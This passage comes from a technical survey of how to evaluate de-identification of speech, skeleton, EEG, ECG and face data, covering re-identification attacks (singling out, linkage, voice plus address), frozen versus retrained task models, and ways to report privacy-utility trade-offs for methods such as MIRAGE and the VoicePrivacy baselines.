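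The 37% chance level applies only to descriptions about as broad as a birthday. Cohen and Nissim also give a much narrower example, "born on March 15th, vegan, speaks Dutch and is a concert pianist". If one American in a million fits that, guessing would isolate someone among 365 people about 0.04% of the time. An attacker who managed it 10% of the time would clearly have learned something from the release, although 10% is far below 37%. Cohen and Nissim therefore focus on very specific descriptions, whose chance level is practically zero. By their definition, a release method is secure if no attacker can use its output to isolate people with such descriptions much more often than by chance.

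This led them to disagree with the 2014 opinion that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out. K-anonymity coarsens a table until every row looks the same as at least k − 1 others. Suppose a table with k = 5 contains a group of five people whose shared description fits almost nobody else in the country. The attacker adds an unrelated condition that about one person in five meets, such as a birthday within a certain ten weeks. The combined description isolates one of the five about 41% of the time, while the chance level for so narrow a description is close to zero. *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (2022) develops more powerful attacks of this kind. A k-anonymous table could still meet the EDPB's No Record Isolation criterion, which depends only on whether a combination of values is unique within the released data.

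### Tests for speech

In *Legally validated evaluation framework for voice anonymization*, Vauquier, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) turn two of the three legal risks into tests for speech. They work for Nijta, a French company that sells voice de-identification. The French data protection authority, CNIL, validated the framework as a way of measuring risk, but this does not certify any de-identifier. The framework sets no general pass mark because Vauquier and colleagues expect the acceptable risk to depend on the use.

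Their linkability test compares a person's de-identified speech with references from a list of people that includes the speaker. The attack succeeds if the speaker scores highest, so the result is a rank-1 accuracy. The test shares only its name with the score-based linkability measure of Gomez-Barrero and colleagues.

The singling-out test works as follows.

1. The attacker averages 30 utterances by one person into a reference vector.
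2. The attacker compares the reference with calibration recordings of everyone in the test group and sets a similarity threshold that one recording in n exceeds, where n is the size of the group.
3. The attacker applies the threshold to new recordings, one entry per person.
4. The attack succeeds if exactly one entry exceeds the threshold, even if it belongs to the wrong person.

Vauquier and colleagues applied both tests to recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers reading sentences aloud, with up to 22,024 people per test. They de-identified the recordings with B1, the VoicePrivacy baseline that replaces the vector describing a speaker's voice, and varied the amount of speech per person. Their strongest attacker, which they call "informed", trains on B1's output and corresponds to the semi-informed attacker of the VoicePrivacy Challenge.

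With one utterance per person, this attacker linked 77% of de-identified recordings to the right person among 20 candidates and 21% among 10,000. On untouched speech, it linked 82% and 35%. B1 therefore gave little protection in the small group, and among 10,000 people the attacker still did about 2,100 times better than guessing. With conversations of three or 30 utterances, linkability after de-identification reached up to 96%, and singling out up to 99%. The EER, between about 10% and 20%, hardly changed with the number of people, and Vauquier and colleagues conclude that it is not sensitive to the true risk.

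That conclusion is a little harsh. The EER is not supposed to vary with the number of candidates, and a value of 10% to 20% already marks B1 as a weak de-identifier. But a data holder cannot tell from the EER that B1 leaves three in four people exposed in a group of 20 and one in five in a group of 10,000. The effect of longer conversations is the more useful finding, because evaluations that score one utterance at a time can miss it.

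A singling-out score near the chance level of 37% is weak evidence of protection. On untouched speech with one utterance per person, the score fell from 57% to 38% as the number of people grew, yet an attacker could still link 35% of those recordings to the right person among 10,000. The test probably misses this because its threshold corresponds to w = 1/n, the setting at which guessing works best. With a threshold a hundred times stricter, guessing would isolate someone only about 1% of the time, and a small leak would be much easier to see. Reporting how often the isolated person is the right one would also help.

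Other researchers have begun to use the tests. *VoxTubeS* (2026), which describes a collection of de-identified synthetic speech, reports results from both for groups of 20 to 1,000 people. However, its attacker compares original references with de-identified speech, as an ignorant attacker would. This is a weak attack, and the tests' legal basis does not make up for that.

### Inferring a profile from the voice

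Vauquier and colleagues left out the third risk, inference. They argue that an attacker would need to have a table of attributes for everyone in the reference data and know how well each combination of them identifies people, which they consider highly unrealistic today.

Rahman and colleagues tested a similar case with 72 celebrity speakers, whose attributes are available from public sources. Based on true gender, age group, accent and profession, 38.9% of the speakers had a unique combination. When classifiers inferred the same four attributes from many utterances of unaltered speech, 31.9% had a unique profile. The classifiers were right about gender for 99% of speakers but about profession for only 60%. These errors did not reliably hide people, since the share of speakers in groups of fewer than five with the same profile rose slightly, from 65.3% with true attributes to 68.1% with inferred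 ones.

A profile can be unique and still be wrong, so uniqueness alone does not identify a person. Profiles that are unique among 72 people would also often match someone else's among thousands. Still, the study shows that an attacker can build such a table for some people, so the reason for leaving inference out is weaker than Vauquier and colleagues suggest.

### A voice with an address

Recordings are usually kept with other information, such as the caller's area in a call centre or a participant's age and postcode in a health study. These details can help an attacker identify someone, as the dog does in the EDPB's example. Thiombiano and colleagues measured how much they help.

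No public dataset pairs voices with detailed personal information, and collecting one would expose the people in it. Thiombiano and colleagues instead gave real voices invented addresses, without using the voice to choose the address. They distributed the 22,024 English speakers from Common Voice over the census areas of Rutland, a small English county, in proportion to each area's population in the 2021 census. Within each area, they matched the census mix of ages and genders as closely as they could, then grouped the speakers into households of one, two, and three or more people.

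Thiombiano and colleagues processed the speech with B1, making separate random choices for each utterance. They tested an ignorant attacker and a semi-informed one. Both knew the speaker's area and, in some tests, the household size.

For each target, the attacker first discards everyone whose known details do not match. It then sets the voice threshold so that one person in the remaining group should match, and succeeds if exactly one does. To measure what the voice adds, Thiombiano and colleagues subtract the chance level from the observed success rate. They calculate the chance level as (1 − 1/m)^(m−1), where m is the number of people left, because a fixed level of 37% would be wrong for very small groups. In a group of two, the chance level is 50%. In a group of one, the address alone has already isolated the person, so the voice adds nothing.

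The results below are for 12,800 people with one utterance each.

| Attacker and known details | People left, on average | Chance level | Isolated | Excess over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-informed, voice only | 12,800 | 0.368 | 0.380 | 0.012 |
| Semi-informed, large census area | 2,583 | 0.368 | 0.419 | 0.052 |
| Semi-informed, medium area | 540 | 0.368 | 0.493 | 0.125 |
| Semi-informed, smallest area | 123 | 0.370 | 0.585 | 0.215 |
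| Semi-informed, smallest area, lives alone | 24 | 0.378 | 0.718 | 0.340 |
| Ignorant, voice only | 12,800 | 0.368 | 0.343 | −0.025 |
| Ignorant, smallest area, lives alone | 24 | 0.378 | 0.395 | 0.017 |

Using voice alone, the semi-informed attacker isolates someone in 38.0% of cases, which looks like guessing. If the attacker also knows the person's address to within the smallest area and that the person lives alone, the rate rises to 71.8%. The chance level rises by only 1.0 percentage point, so this extra information hardly isolates anyone by itself. It cuts the crowd from 12,800 people to about 24, and in a group that small, the little identity that B1 leaves in the voice is often enough to make one person stand out, even though the voice-only test barely detected it.

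The attacker ignorant of the de-identifier gains much less. Its excess is 0.017, which is still larger than the standard error of under 0.004. Knowing the de-identifier therefore helps an attacker more when it also has an address.

The adjusted chance level matters most in small datasets. Among 30 people, knowing the smallest census area leaves an average of 1.3 candidates, and the chance level is 88%. An evaluator who kept the fixed 37% chance level would estimate the voice's contribution at up to six times its real value, or about thirty times for people who live alone.

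Partial information also helps the attacker. When the attacker knew the location of only 10% of the speakers, isolation was already higher than with the voice alone, mostly because of the speakers whose location was known. An address adds less when there is more speech. Among 3,200 people, the semi-informed attacker's voice-only rate rose from 0.42 with one utterance to 0.55 with three and 0.95 with 30.

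The figures depend on the set-up. The addresses are synthetic, so a speaker's accent reveals nothing about where they live. In real data, an accent that survives de-identification could give the attacker another clue, but neighbours and relatives who sound alike would be harder to tell apart. The attacker's information is also always correct for the people it covers, and group sizes would differ in areas with more or fewer residents than Rutland's. As in the test by Vauquier and colleagues, isolating the wrong person counts as success, so 0.718 is not the share of people the attacker identified.

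B1 is also an old de-identifier, carried over from the 2022 competition. A better one would leave less identity in the voice, so an address would add less. But the semi-informed attacker is the 2024 type, and newer attackers would probably extract more identity from the same speech.

A data holder can run the same check without inventing addresses. The clinic could list every detail it will release with its skeletons, count how many patients share each combination, and repeat the attack within those groups. If it published each patient's sex and one of five age bands, and the 40 patients were spread evenly, each group would have four patients. An attacker who knew a patient's age and sex would then guess right 25% of the time, instead of 2.5%, before looking at any skeletons.

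## Measuring task accuracy on de-identified data

A de-identifier that replaced every recording with silence would pass all the leakage tests described so far, so the evaluator also has to measure a task model's accuracy on the de-identified data. That accuracy depends heavily on how the model was trained. In the clinic example, the network recognised 37.0% of actions in MIRAGE's output after training on original skeletons, and 83.9% after training on de-identified ones.

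### Frozen and retrained task models

A frozen task model tests whether existing systems still work on de-identified data, which matters to a hospital that can't change the sleep-staging software it has bought. A retrained task model tests whether the data still contains the information needed for the task, in any form. A research group that plans to train its own model can use such data even if no existing software can process it.

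The organisers of the VoicePrivacy Challenge have switched between frozen speech recognisers and ones retrained on de-identified speech. In 2020 they used both. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021) reports that retraining sometimes brought the recogniser's errors back almost to the level for original speech, so *The VoicePrivacy 2022 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2022) used a retrained recogniser. *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) switched to frozen models to make sure that the words and emotions reach the user undistorted, and because evaluation runs much faster. Tomashenko and colleagues add that a frozen model better reflects how usable the speech is in practice. The 2026 edition also uses a frozen recogniser, according to *Listen to the Features* (2026). Results from 2022 and 2024 therefore measure different things, even where the metric has the same name.

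Task accuracy measured on de-identified data is a lower bound, because a better task model might get more out of the same data. A weak task model makes a de-identifier look worse than it is, so the de-identifier's developers have a good reason to look for a stronger task model.

A third design trains the task model on de-identified data and tests it on original data. It suits a holder who releases recordings so that others can build models for ordinary use. Dinh and Jin (2026), in *Unsafe2Safe*, did this with photographs in which an image editor had rewritten faces, documents and other private details. A classifier of indoor scenes was right 83.9% of the time after training on the originals and between 77.1% and 80.7% after training on the main versions of the edited photographs. On questions about images, accuracy was 60.6% after training on the originals and 70.9% after training on edited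 photographs. But training on photographs from a rival tool that only replaces faces also raised accuracy, to 66.3%, so the model trained on originals may have been poor.

### Measures by type of data

| Data and task | Usual measure | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, transcription | Word error rate (WER) | No fixed value; can exceed 100% |
| Speech, emotion | Unweighted average recall (UAR) | 25% for four emotions |
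| Skeletons, actions | Accuracy of the top choice | About 2% for 49 actions |
| EEG, sleep stages | Accuracy, F1 per stage, macro-F1 | Depends on how common each stage is |
| ECG, heart rhythm | Macro-AUROC | 0.5 |
| Eye images, gaze | Mean angular error | Depends on how widely people look around |

The word error rate counts the recogniser's mistakes against the correct transcript:

WER = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / words in the correct transcript.

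If a speech recognizer transcribes "the nurse checked the patient's pulse" as "the nurse checked patient's purse", one word is missing and one is wrong, so the WER is 2/6, or 33%.

An average WER can hide a serious fault. When Champion and colleagues converted speech to their 40 target voices, a frozen recogniser had an average WER of 7.30%, compared with 4.15% on the original speech. For one of those voices, some converted segments began with unintelligible sounds. They tried another 100 voices and found three with the same fault, the worst with a WER of 59.37%. The recordings that supplied the faulty voices contained singing. An evaluator who tests only one target voice could easily miss this fault.

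Accuracy is misleading when some classes are much more common than others. In the ECG data of Ki and colleagues, 77.3% of the eight-second windows show a normal rhythm. After heavy random noise, the frozen classifier was still right 77.0% of the time, which it could achieve by calling almost everything normal. The failure shows up in the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the classifier scores a random window with a given rhythm higher than a random window without it. Noise cut the macro-AUROC, the average over the four rhythms, from 0.998 to 0.616.

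Averaging over classes requires enough examples of each. The rarest rhythm makes up 0.3% of the data, so the main test of 500 windows would contain only one or two examples. Ki and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with all 469 examples of it in the test data and 469 windows of every other rhythm.

For emotions, unweighted average recall is similarly the share of each emotion's examples that the model recognises, averaged with equal weight for every emotion. Sleep researchers often calculate an F1 score for each sleep stage, as for each person in an identification test, and average these scores to get macro-F1. For the EEG de-identifier of Fuhrmeister and colleagues, a newly trained staging model had an accuracy of 0.77, against 0.78 on original data, and macro-F1 fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. But the F1 for REM sleep fell from 0.75 to 0.67, which would matter to a laboratory that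 studies REM sleep. The report should include the score for each class as well as the average.

For gaze, angular error is the angle between the estimated and true directions. On a screen 60 centimetres away, an error of one degree is about one centimetre. The evaluator should also report the error from always guessing the average direction. In the lensless-gaze audit, the median person looked at only two regions, so this constant guess might be quite accurate.

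### MIRAGE and two competing methods

Carr and colleagues designed MIRAGE for live streams of skeleton data and wanted existing action recognisers to work unchanged on its output. For each new frame, a network uses that frame and earlier ones to compute a correction for every joint, without needing future frames or another person's skeleton. The network is trained to produce output on which identity classifiers fail but action classifiers succeed, while another network penalises output that does not look like real skeleton data.

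Carr's group compared MIRAGE with two other methods. Like MIRAGE, the method of Moon and colleagues adds a learned correction, but it treats each frame separately and trains with a frozen action classifier. DisentangledTMR, the group's earlier method, is a form of retargeting, so it needs another person's skeleton as well as the complete clip. The results below come from the same test as the clinic example, with SGN as both the attacker and the task model.

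| Method | Actions, frozen | Identity, frozen | Actions, retrained | Identity, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 89.1% | 75.4% | 89.1% | 75.4% |
| Moon and colleagues | 88.7% | 44.3% | 88.7% | 69.4% |
| DisentangledTMR | 75.8% | 22.1% | 55.4% | 12.2% |
| MIRAGE | 37.0% | 10.4% | 83.9% | 43.4% |

With frozen models, MIRAGE leaks less identity than DisentangledTMR but preserves far fewer actions. With retrained models, MIRAGE leaks more identity and preserves more actions. MIRAGE changes the skeletons into a form that existing models cannot interpret, but a model that learns the new form can still recover much of the information about both actions and identity. DisentangledTMR produces ordinary-looking skeletons and replaces the body, which removes the limb lengths that help an attacker most.

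Carr and colleagues treat the retrained results as the main ones, and so overstate how much task accuracy DisentangledTMR loses in exchange for its stronger protection. Its frozen task model recognises 75.8% of actions, and a user who retrains and gets 55.4% can go back to the frozen model. An attacker can also choose the better of two models, and so identify 22.1% of recordings instead of 12.2%. If everyone uses the better of their two models, DisentangledTMR gives 75.8% for actions and 22.1% for identity, against 83.9% and 43.4% for MIRAGE. A user who can retrain therefore gains eight points of task accuracy from MIRAGE, but with about twice the leakage. For a user who can't retrain, MIRAGE is worse on both measures. It gives only 37.0% for actions, and identity stays at 43.4% because the attacker may still retrain.

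This comparison probably makes DisentangledTMR look better than it is. Retraining should not normally make both the attacker and the task model worse, and a second network, MixFormer, showed the same pattern. The de-identified training data may differ from the test data, as seems to have happened with the speech system T10-2. Carr and colleagues ran six retrained attackers against MIRAGE but report only two against DisentangledTMR, so a better attacker might identify more than 22.1%.

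The method of Moon and colleagues hardly affects task accuracy, but it removes little identity information once the attacker retrains. Tested only against a frozen attacker, it would have looked excellent, with leakage down by 31 points and task accuracy down by less than half a point.

MIRAGE seems to fail with frozen models because its action classifiers keep learning alongside the de-identifier. The classifiers can adapt to strange skeletons, so training does little to make the de-identifier produce ordinary ones. When Carr and colleagues removed these classifiers from one training run, frozen action recognition rose from 29.7% to 74.2%, but the retrained attacker's accuracy also rose, from 41.9% to 57.2%.

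The data holder can also weaken the correction after training. At 30% of full strength, a frozen task model recognised 77.7% of actions, about as many as with DisentangledTMR, but a retrained attacker identified the person in 59.6% of recordings.

The retrained results have the same pattern on two other datasets, although Carr and colleagues ran MIRAGE only once on each. On ETRI-Activity3D, with 100 people, MIRAGE kept 84.9% of actions and leaked 17.8% of identities, while DisentangledTMR kept 40.8% and leaked 2.5%. Carr and colleagues left out frozen action scores on NTU RGB+D 120 because their frozen classifier could name only 49 of the 120 actions, and its errors on the rest would have counted as damage from the de-identifier.

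### Stand-ins for task accuracy

Training a task model takes labels and time, so many papers report an easier measure instead, most commonly distortion, the distance between the original signal and the altered one. Results from Carr and colleagues, which include the older retargeting method DMR, show that distortion can be a poor predictor of task accuracy.

| Method | Average shift per joint | Actions, frozen | Actions, retrained |
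|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and colleagues | 8.7 cm | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| Random noise | 10.8 cm | 7.3% | – |
| DMR | 20.2 cm | 5.0% | 43.1% |
| MIRAGE | 20.9 cm | 37.0% | 83.9% |
| DisentangledTMR | 21.1 cm | 75.8% | 55.4% |

The last three methods move the joints by almost the same distance, yet the frozen model's task accuracy on their output ranges from 5.0% to 75.8%. Random noise moves the joints half as far but eliminates almost all of the frozen model's accuracy, because it makes every joint jump between frames.

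Heart recordings give a similar result. Ki and colleagues measured distortion as the size of the change relative to the size of the signal. PP-VAE distorted the signal less than REACT (11.9% against 18.2%), but diagnoses from its output were much less accurate (macro-AUROC 0.64 against 0.90). PP-VAE's output is almost a flat line, which is numerically close to a heartbeat but useless to a cardiologist. Very low distortion can also mean that the de-identifier did nothing. PrivECG changed the signal by only 0.3% and kept the diagnosis intact, but the attacker was still right 96.6% of the time.

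Some researchers count similarity to the original image against a de-identification method. Dinh and Jin call two standard measures of image similarity "cheating scores", because a de-identifier can score well by copying the original. Tools that changed only faces and left name badges and posters readable had the best scores on both measures, as those scores are usually interpreted.

For faces, Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2024), in *SEBA*, used the confidence of a face detector, reasoning that a detector trained on natural photographs will be confident only if the altered face looks fairly natural. On photographs of 100 celebrities, DeepPrivacy, which replaces each face with a synthetic one, scored as high as the originals, while blurring and masking the eyes scored much lower. This measure is sensible if the user wants to count faces or publish a natural-looking crowd scene. But it doesn't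 measure whether the new face has the old one's expression, age or direction of gaze, so a user who studies emotions could find the highest-scoring images useless.

A task model may be standing in for a human user. Tomashenko and colleagues point out that a lower WER does not always mean that people find the speech easier to understand. The 2024 challenge had no listening tests, so its results are weak evidence of how well the speech would serve a human transcriber.

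### De-identifiers tuned on the model that scores them

Many de-identifiers are trained with a task model, and some papers then use the same model to measure task accuracy. Ki and colleagues trained their ECG de-identifier, REAN, with a frozen diagnosis classifier and scored it with that classifier. The macro-AUROC was 0.9982 on the original recordings and 0.9991 on the de-identified ones. On 20,000 windows, it rose from 0.9867 to 0.9945 after de-identification.

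De-identification cannot add information about a patient's heart rhythm, so REAN probably improves accuracy by adapting the signal to this particular classifier. When Ki and colleagues trained REAN for diagnosis alone, with no privacy term, the classifier's accuracy rose from 0.978 to 0.990. The same changes might not help another hospital's software or a cardiologist. Ki and colleagues tried three new network designs for the attacker but scored the diagnosis only with the original classifier, so how well REAN's output works with other diagnostic models is unknown.

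Moon and colleagues avoided the problem by training with one action classifier and scoring with another. Carr and colleagues reran this method, using an SGN action classifier to help train the de-identifier. SGN's frozen accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, while MixFormer, which was not used in training, lost 2.4 points. The MixFormer loss is small, but it is six times what an evaluator would have reported from SGN alone. For the EEG de-identifier, the newly trained staging model provides a similar check, although it has the same design as the one used in training.

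Overlapping data can have the same effect as a shared model. In the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge, one team broke the rules by using an emotion recogniser trained on IEMOCAP to choose replacement voices. IEMOCAP is a collection of acted conversations that was also used for the emotion test. The team later substituted a recogniser trained on other data and found that the violation had made little difference.

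A score above the clear level can also have an innocent cause. *Anonymizing Speech with Generative Adversarial Networks to Preserve Speaker Privacy* (2022) reports that a de-identifier lowered the WER on a collection of accented English from 12.82% to 10.98%. The de-identifier transcribes the speech with its own recogniser and then resynthesises it. Its recogniser was apparently better than the evaluator's, and the new speech had less accent. The words were easier to recognise, but a stronger evaluation recogniser would probably have made fewer errors on the original speech and shown less benefit from de-identification.

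### Tasks nobody foresaw

A data holder rarely knows every use that people will make of a release. The 2024 VoicePrivacy system T8-1 transcribes speech and has a synthetic voice read the text aloud. Its EER of 49.5% was the highest in the competition, and its WER of 3.75% was the third best in the top privacy category. But the emotion recogniser's UAR fell from 71% on original speech to 30.6% (guessing would give 25%), and it recognised almost no sad utterances. An evaluation of transcription alone would have missed this loss and made the system look nearly ideal. *VoicePAT* (2023), which describes a toolkit for evaluating voice de-identifiers, notes that replacing speech in this way also removes signs of the speaker's health.

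MIRAGE may have a similar weakness. Carr and colleagues name a gait-assessment clinic as a possible user, but they tested only action recognition. MIRAGE moves the leg joints by 25 centimetres on average, more than twice as far as the spine joints. A classifier can still distinguish kicking from clapping after such a change, but a physiotherapist might get no usable measurements of stride length or knee angle.

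The evaluator should score at least one task that played no part in training or tuning the de-identifier, preferably one that relies on different features of the signal. The report should list the tasks tested and make no claim about others. If the released data don't support a later use, the holder can't always fix this with a second release, because two altered versions of the same recording may give an attacker more information than one.

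### Which results belong side by side

The attacker and the user choose independently, so each should have the best model available to them. The attacker's best model is always the better of the frozen and retrained versions, while the user's depends on the situation.

| How people will use the release | Task model | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| With existing models that they cannot change | Frozen | Better of frozen and retrained |
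| To train and run new models on de-identified data | Better of frozen and retrained | Better of frozen and retrained |
| To train models that will run on original data | Trained on de-identified data, tested on original data | Better of frozen and retrained, attacking the released training data |

For REAN, the first row pairs the macro-AUROC of 0.9991 with the retrained attacker's accuracy of 0.886. The paper's main comparison uses the frozen attacker's accuracy of 0.000 instead. Comparing a frozen attacker with a frozen task model is consistent, but it only describes performance before either model is retrained.

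An evaluation should not pair a frozen attacker with a retrained task model. Dinh and Jin come close to doing so, since they train new task models on edited photographs but measure facial similarity with a ready-made face recogniser. An attacker who has the software and labelled recordings can retrain just as a user can. The pairing might be defensible if the data holder released the data with action labels and kept the software secret. But many research datasets also contain a code for each participant, and an attacker could train on those codes to learn which features still distinguish people after de-identification.

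The two results should also come from the same recordings where possible. Carr and colleagues measured identification on 18,932 recordings and actions on 15,474, because they left two-person actions out of the task test. This probably makes little difference. The mismatch is larger in the VoicePrivacy Challenge, which measures identity and transcription on audiobooks and emotion on IEMOCAP, which has only ten speakers, too few for a useful identification test. Tomashenko and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch may bias comparisons between systems. Angry or tearful speech could reveal more or less about the speaker than calm reading does, and we can't tell which from results on two different datasets.

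## Reporting leakage and task accuracy together

Each setting of a de-identifier has an operating point, which consists of the attacker's success and the task model's accuracy at that setting. Researchers report operating points as a table, a curve, a front or a single score. A single score is the easiest to read, but it depends most on choices that readers can't see. Carr and colleagues tested few enough skeleton methods that their results can be shown in all four forms.

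### A table of operating points

The identity and action columns below come from the SGN network, retrained on each method's output both as attacker and as task model.

| Method | Identity | Actions | Leakage removed | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 75.4% | 89.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Moon and colleagues | 69.4% | 88.7% | 8% | 99.5% |
| MIRAGE | 43.4% | 83.9% | 44% | 94% |
| DisentangledTMR | 12.2% | 55.4% | 87% | 61% |

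The last two columns put both results on a scale between chance and the clear level:

leakage removed = (clear level − attacker's accuracy) / (clear level − chance),

accuracy kept = (task accuracy − chance) / (clear level − chance).

Chance accuracy is 2.5% for identifying 40 people and 2.0% for recognizing 49 actions. Measured above chance, MIRAGE removes (75.4 − 43.4) / (75.4 − 2.5) = 44% of the leakage and keeps (83.9 − 2.0) / (89.1 − 2.0) = 94% of the action accuracy.

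A table lets readers weigh leakage against task accuracy themselves, but it covers only the settings that were tested. The results also depend on the scale the evaluator chooses for leakage. Measuring it as the minimum information in bits, using Fano's inequality, raises the share that MIRAGE removes from 44% to 58%, and the share that DisentangledTMR removes from 87% to 95%.

### A curve for each method

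Many de-identifiers have adjustable strength, and testing one at several strengths gives a curve instead of a single row in the table. With MIRAGE, the data holder adjusts the strength by choosing how much to shrink the correction after training. Carr and colleagues tried this on four copies of MIRAGE, trained with different weights on privacy. The table shows the copy trained with the weight they used for their main results.

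| Strength | Identity, retrained | Actions, retrained | Actions, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.9% | 88.9% | 87.0% |
| 30% | 59.6% | 85.3% | 77.7% |
| 50% | 48.9% | 83.8% | 62.8% |
| 70% | 45.1% | 84.1% | 47.3% |
| 100% | 41.9% | 83.7% | 29.7% |

For a user who retrains, full strength is clearly better than half strength, because the attacker loses seven points and action recognition stays the same. A user with a frozen model gets the same seven-point reduction but loses more than half of the task accuracy. The de-identifier therefore has two curves, one for retrained models and one for frozen models, and a plot needs a label identifying which one it shows.

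The curve also shows that, for users who retrain, the method of Moon and colleagues performs much like MIRAGE at very low strength. At 10% strength, MIRAGE gives 69.9% for identity and 88.9% for actions, compared with 69.4% and 88.7% for their method. The table of single operating points did not show this similarity.

Curves can mislead when "strength" means different things, because different results can then appear at the same value on the axis. Carr and colleagues also trained MIRAGE with the correction fixed at 30% from the start. Averaged over five copies, the retrained attacker identified 48.7% of recordings and the retrained task model recognised 84.1% of actions. Shrinking the correction to 30% in a finished copy instead gave 59.6% and 85.3%.

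A data holder can achieve results between those of two methods by processing some recordings with one and the rest with the other. Without such mixing, the line between their two points on a curve is usually a guess. The VoicePrivacy system T8-5 mixed synthetic readings of transcripts with converted voices. According to Tomashenko and colleagues, its three versions used voice conversion 20%, 32.5% and 40% of the time. The average leakage of a mixture lies between those of the two methods, but people whose utterances go through the weaker one get only its protection.

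### The Pareto front

One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure of risk and usefulness and better on at least one. Thees, Müller and Templ (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off Curve*, use this definition to compare synthetic versions of an Austrian income survey. The methods that no other method dominates form the Pareto front.

None of the three skeleton methods dominates another. But Carr and colleagues also tested two older retargeting methods, DMR and PMR, with retrained models. DMR gave 38.1% for identity and 43.1% for actions, and PMR gave 24.2% and 19.9%. DisentangledTMR beats both methods on both measures. The main use of a front is to let a data holder rule out methods like these without deciding how much privacy is worth.

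Being on the front is weak evidence that a method is good, though, because the original data and an empty file are normally both on it. A tiny difference can also keep a poor method there. With frozen models, random noise gave 21.8% for identity and 7.3% for actions, while DisentangledTMR gave 22.1% and 75.8%. DisentangledTMR does not dominate the noise, because the noise leaks 0.3 points less, even though DisentangledTMR's own identity result varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Only MIRAGE, with 10.4% and 37.0%, dominates the noise and removes it from the front.

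With ten measures instead of two, almost every method is best at something, so the front includes nearly all of them. Thees and colleagues therefore average five measures of risk into one score and five of utility into another. Rescaling a measure can then change which methods dominate which, because its scale determines how much it contributes to the average. Without averaging, rescaling that preserves the order of a measure's values has no such effect.

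### Putting weights on the two results

Choosing a single winner requires deciding how much accuracy is worth. The simplest score is a weighted average of leakage removed and accuracy kept. The table below shows this score, in percent, with equal weights and with accuracy weighted three times as heavily. The first two rows use the retrained results. The other rows replace the retrained attacker with the strongest one that Carr and colleagues tested against each method, and the last two rows also use the better of the frozen and retrained task models.

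| Attacker and task model | Weight on accuracy | Moon and colleagues | MIRAGE | DisentangledTMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both retrained | Equal | 54 | 69 | 74 |
| Both retrained | Three times | 77 | 81 | 68 |
| Strongest attacker, retrained task model | Equal | 54 | 65 | 67 |
| Strongest attacker, retrained task model | Three times | 77 | 79 | 64 |
| Strongest attacker, better task model | Equal | 54 | 65 | 79 |
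| Strongest attacker, better task model | Three times | 77 | 79 | 82 |

With retrained models, DisentangledTMR scores highest when leakage and task accuracy have equal weight, and MIRAGE scores highest when accuracy has triple weight. The strongest attackers raise identification from 43.4% to 49.3% for MIRAGE and from 12.2% to 22.1% for DisentangledTMR, while the method of Moon and colleagues stays at 69.4%. Against these attackers, MIRAGE removes 36% of the leakage and DisentangledTMR removes 73%. The same method still scores highest under each weighting, but DisentangledTMR's lead under equal weights shrinks from five points to two.

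The choice of task model matters more than the weighting. If users keep running the frozen action recogniser on DisentangledTMR's output, the accuracy retained rises from 61% to 85%, and DisentangledTMR scores best under both weightings.

An evaluator can report the weights at which the best-scoring method changes instead of defending one weight. With retrained models, moving from the method of Moon and colleagues to MIRAGE loses 5.5 points of retained accuracy and removes another 35.7 points of leakage, or about 6.5 per point of accuracy lost. Moving from MIRAGE to DisentangledTMR removes only 1.3 points of leakage per point of accuracy lost. MIRAGE therefore scores best when accuracy counts between 1.3 and 6.5 times as much as leakage. With the strongest attackers and better task models, that range narrows to 4.0–5.0. A data holder who can't name an exact weight can probably still tell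 whether it falls in such a range.

These results are somewhat biased toward DisentangledTMR, because it was tested against fewer retrained attackers than MIRAGE. If a better attacker identified 29% of DisentangledTMR's recordings instead of 22%, the two methods would tie in the last row. Weights also cannot represent hard requirements. For example, a clinic that needs to process a live stream cannot use DisentangledTMR, whatever its score.

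### Areas under the curve

Some researchers summarise a curve's many operating points by the area beneath it, as Todt and colleagues do in the SEBA framework. They put privacy on the horizontal axis and utility on the vertical axis, run each de-identifier at several settings and compute the area. For a method with only one setting, they use the area of the rectangle between its point and the origin. They attack each method both directly and after a network has tried to undo the de-identification, and keep the smaller area.

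For the rescaled results with retrained models, the rectangle has an area of 0.87 × 0.61 = 0.53 for DisentangledTMR and 0.08 for the method of Moon and colleagues. The MIRAGE curve from the table of strengths, extended to the original data, has an area of 0.44. The rectangle for the full-strength setting alone accounts for 0.43 of this.

DisentangledTMR has the larger area mainly because it scores higher on privacy. The calculation treats keeping 61% of the accuracy as 61% as good as keeping all of it. But if the clinic has no use for data that keeps less than 60%, and the rectangles start at that level instead of at chance, DisentangledTMR's area falls to 0.01 and MIRAGE's is 0.15. The choice of starting point therefore implicitly weights accuracy against privacy.

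The same problem affects hypervolume, a measure from multi-objective optimisation. It is the area, or the volume when there are more than two measures, that a set of operating points dominates relative to a chosen reference point. Hypervolume is useful for measuring what one method adds to a collection. With the reference point at chance accuracy and no leakage removed, the three skeleton methods together cover 0.68. Leaving out MIRAGE would lower the total to 0.56, while leaving out the method of Moon and colleagues would lower it by less than 0.01.

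An area also includes settings that no data holder would choose, and it depends on which attack the evaluator ran. In the experiment by Todt and colleagues on face images, blurring beat eye masking under the direct attack, but the ranking switched when the attacker first tried to reverse the anonymization. Keeping the smaller of the two areas is a good precaution. Taking the stronger attack at each setting before computing the area is stricter, because the result can only be smaller or the same.

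### The VoicePrivacy ranking rule

The VoicePrivacy organisers set minimum equal error rates (EERs) and rank the systems that reach each minimum by usefulness alone, instead of combining the two results. In 2022 the minimums were 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, and since 2024 they have been 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Each minimum has two rankings, one by word error rate (WER) and one by emotion recognition (UAR). Tomashenko and colleagues argue that this fits users' expectations of privacy and gives entrants clear targets.

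The 2026 baselines from Miao and colleagues show how it works:

| De-identifier | EER | WER | UAR | Highest minimum reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 3.91% | 1.84% | 71.06% | – |
| B2 | 4.71% | 9.96% | 53.49% | None |
| B4 | 14.33% | 5.90% | 42.78% | 10% |
| B3 | 16.85% | 4.31% | 35.24% | 10% |
| B5 | 21.28% | 4.44% | 38.25% | 20% |

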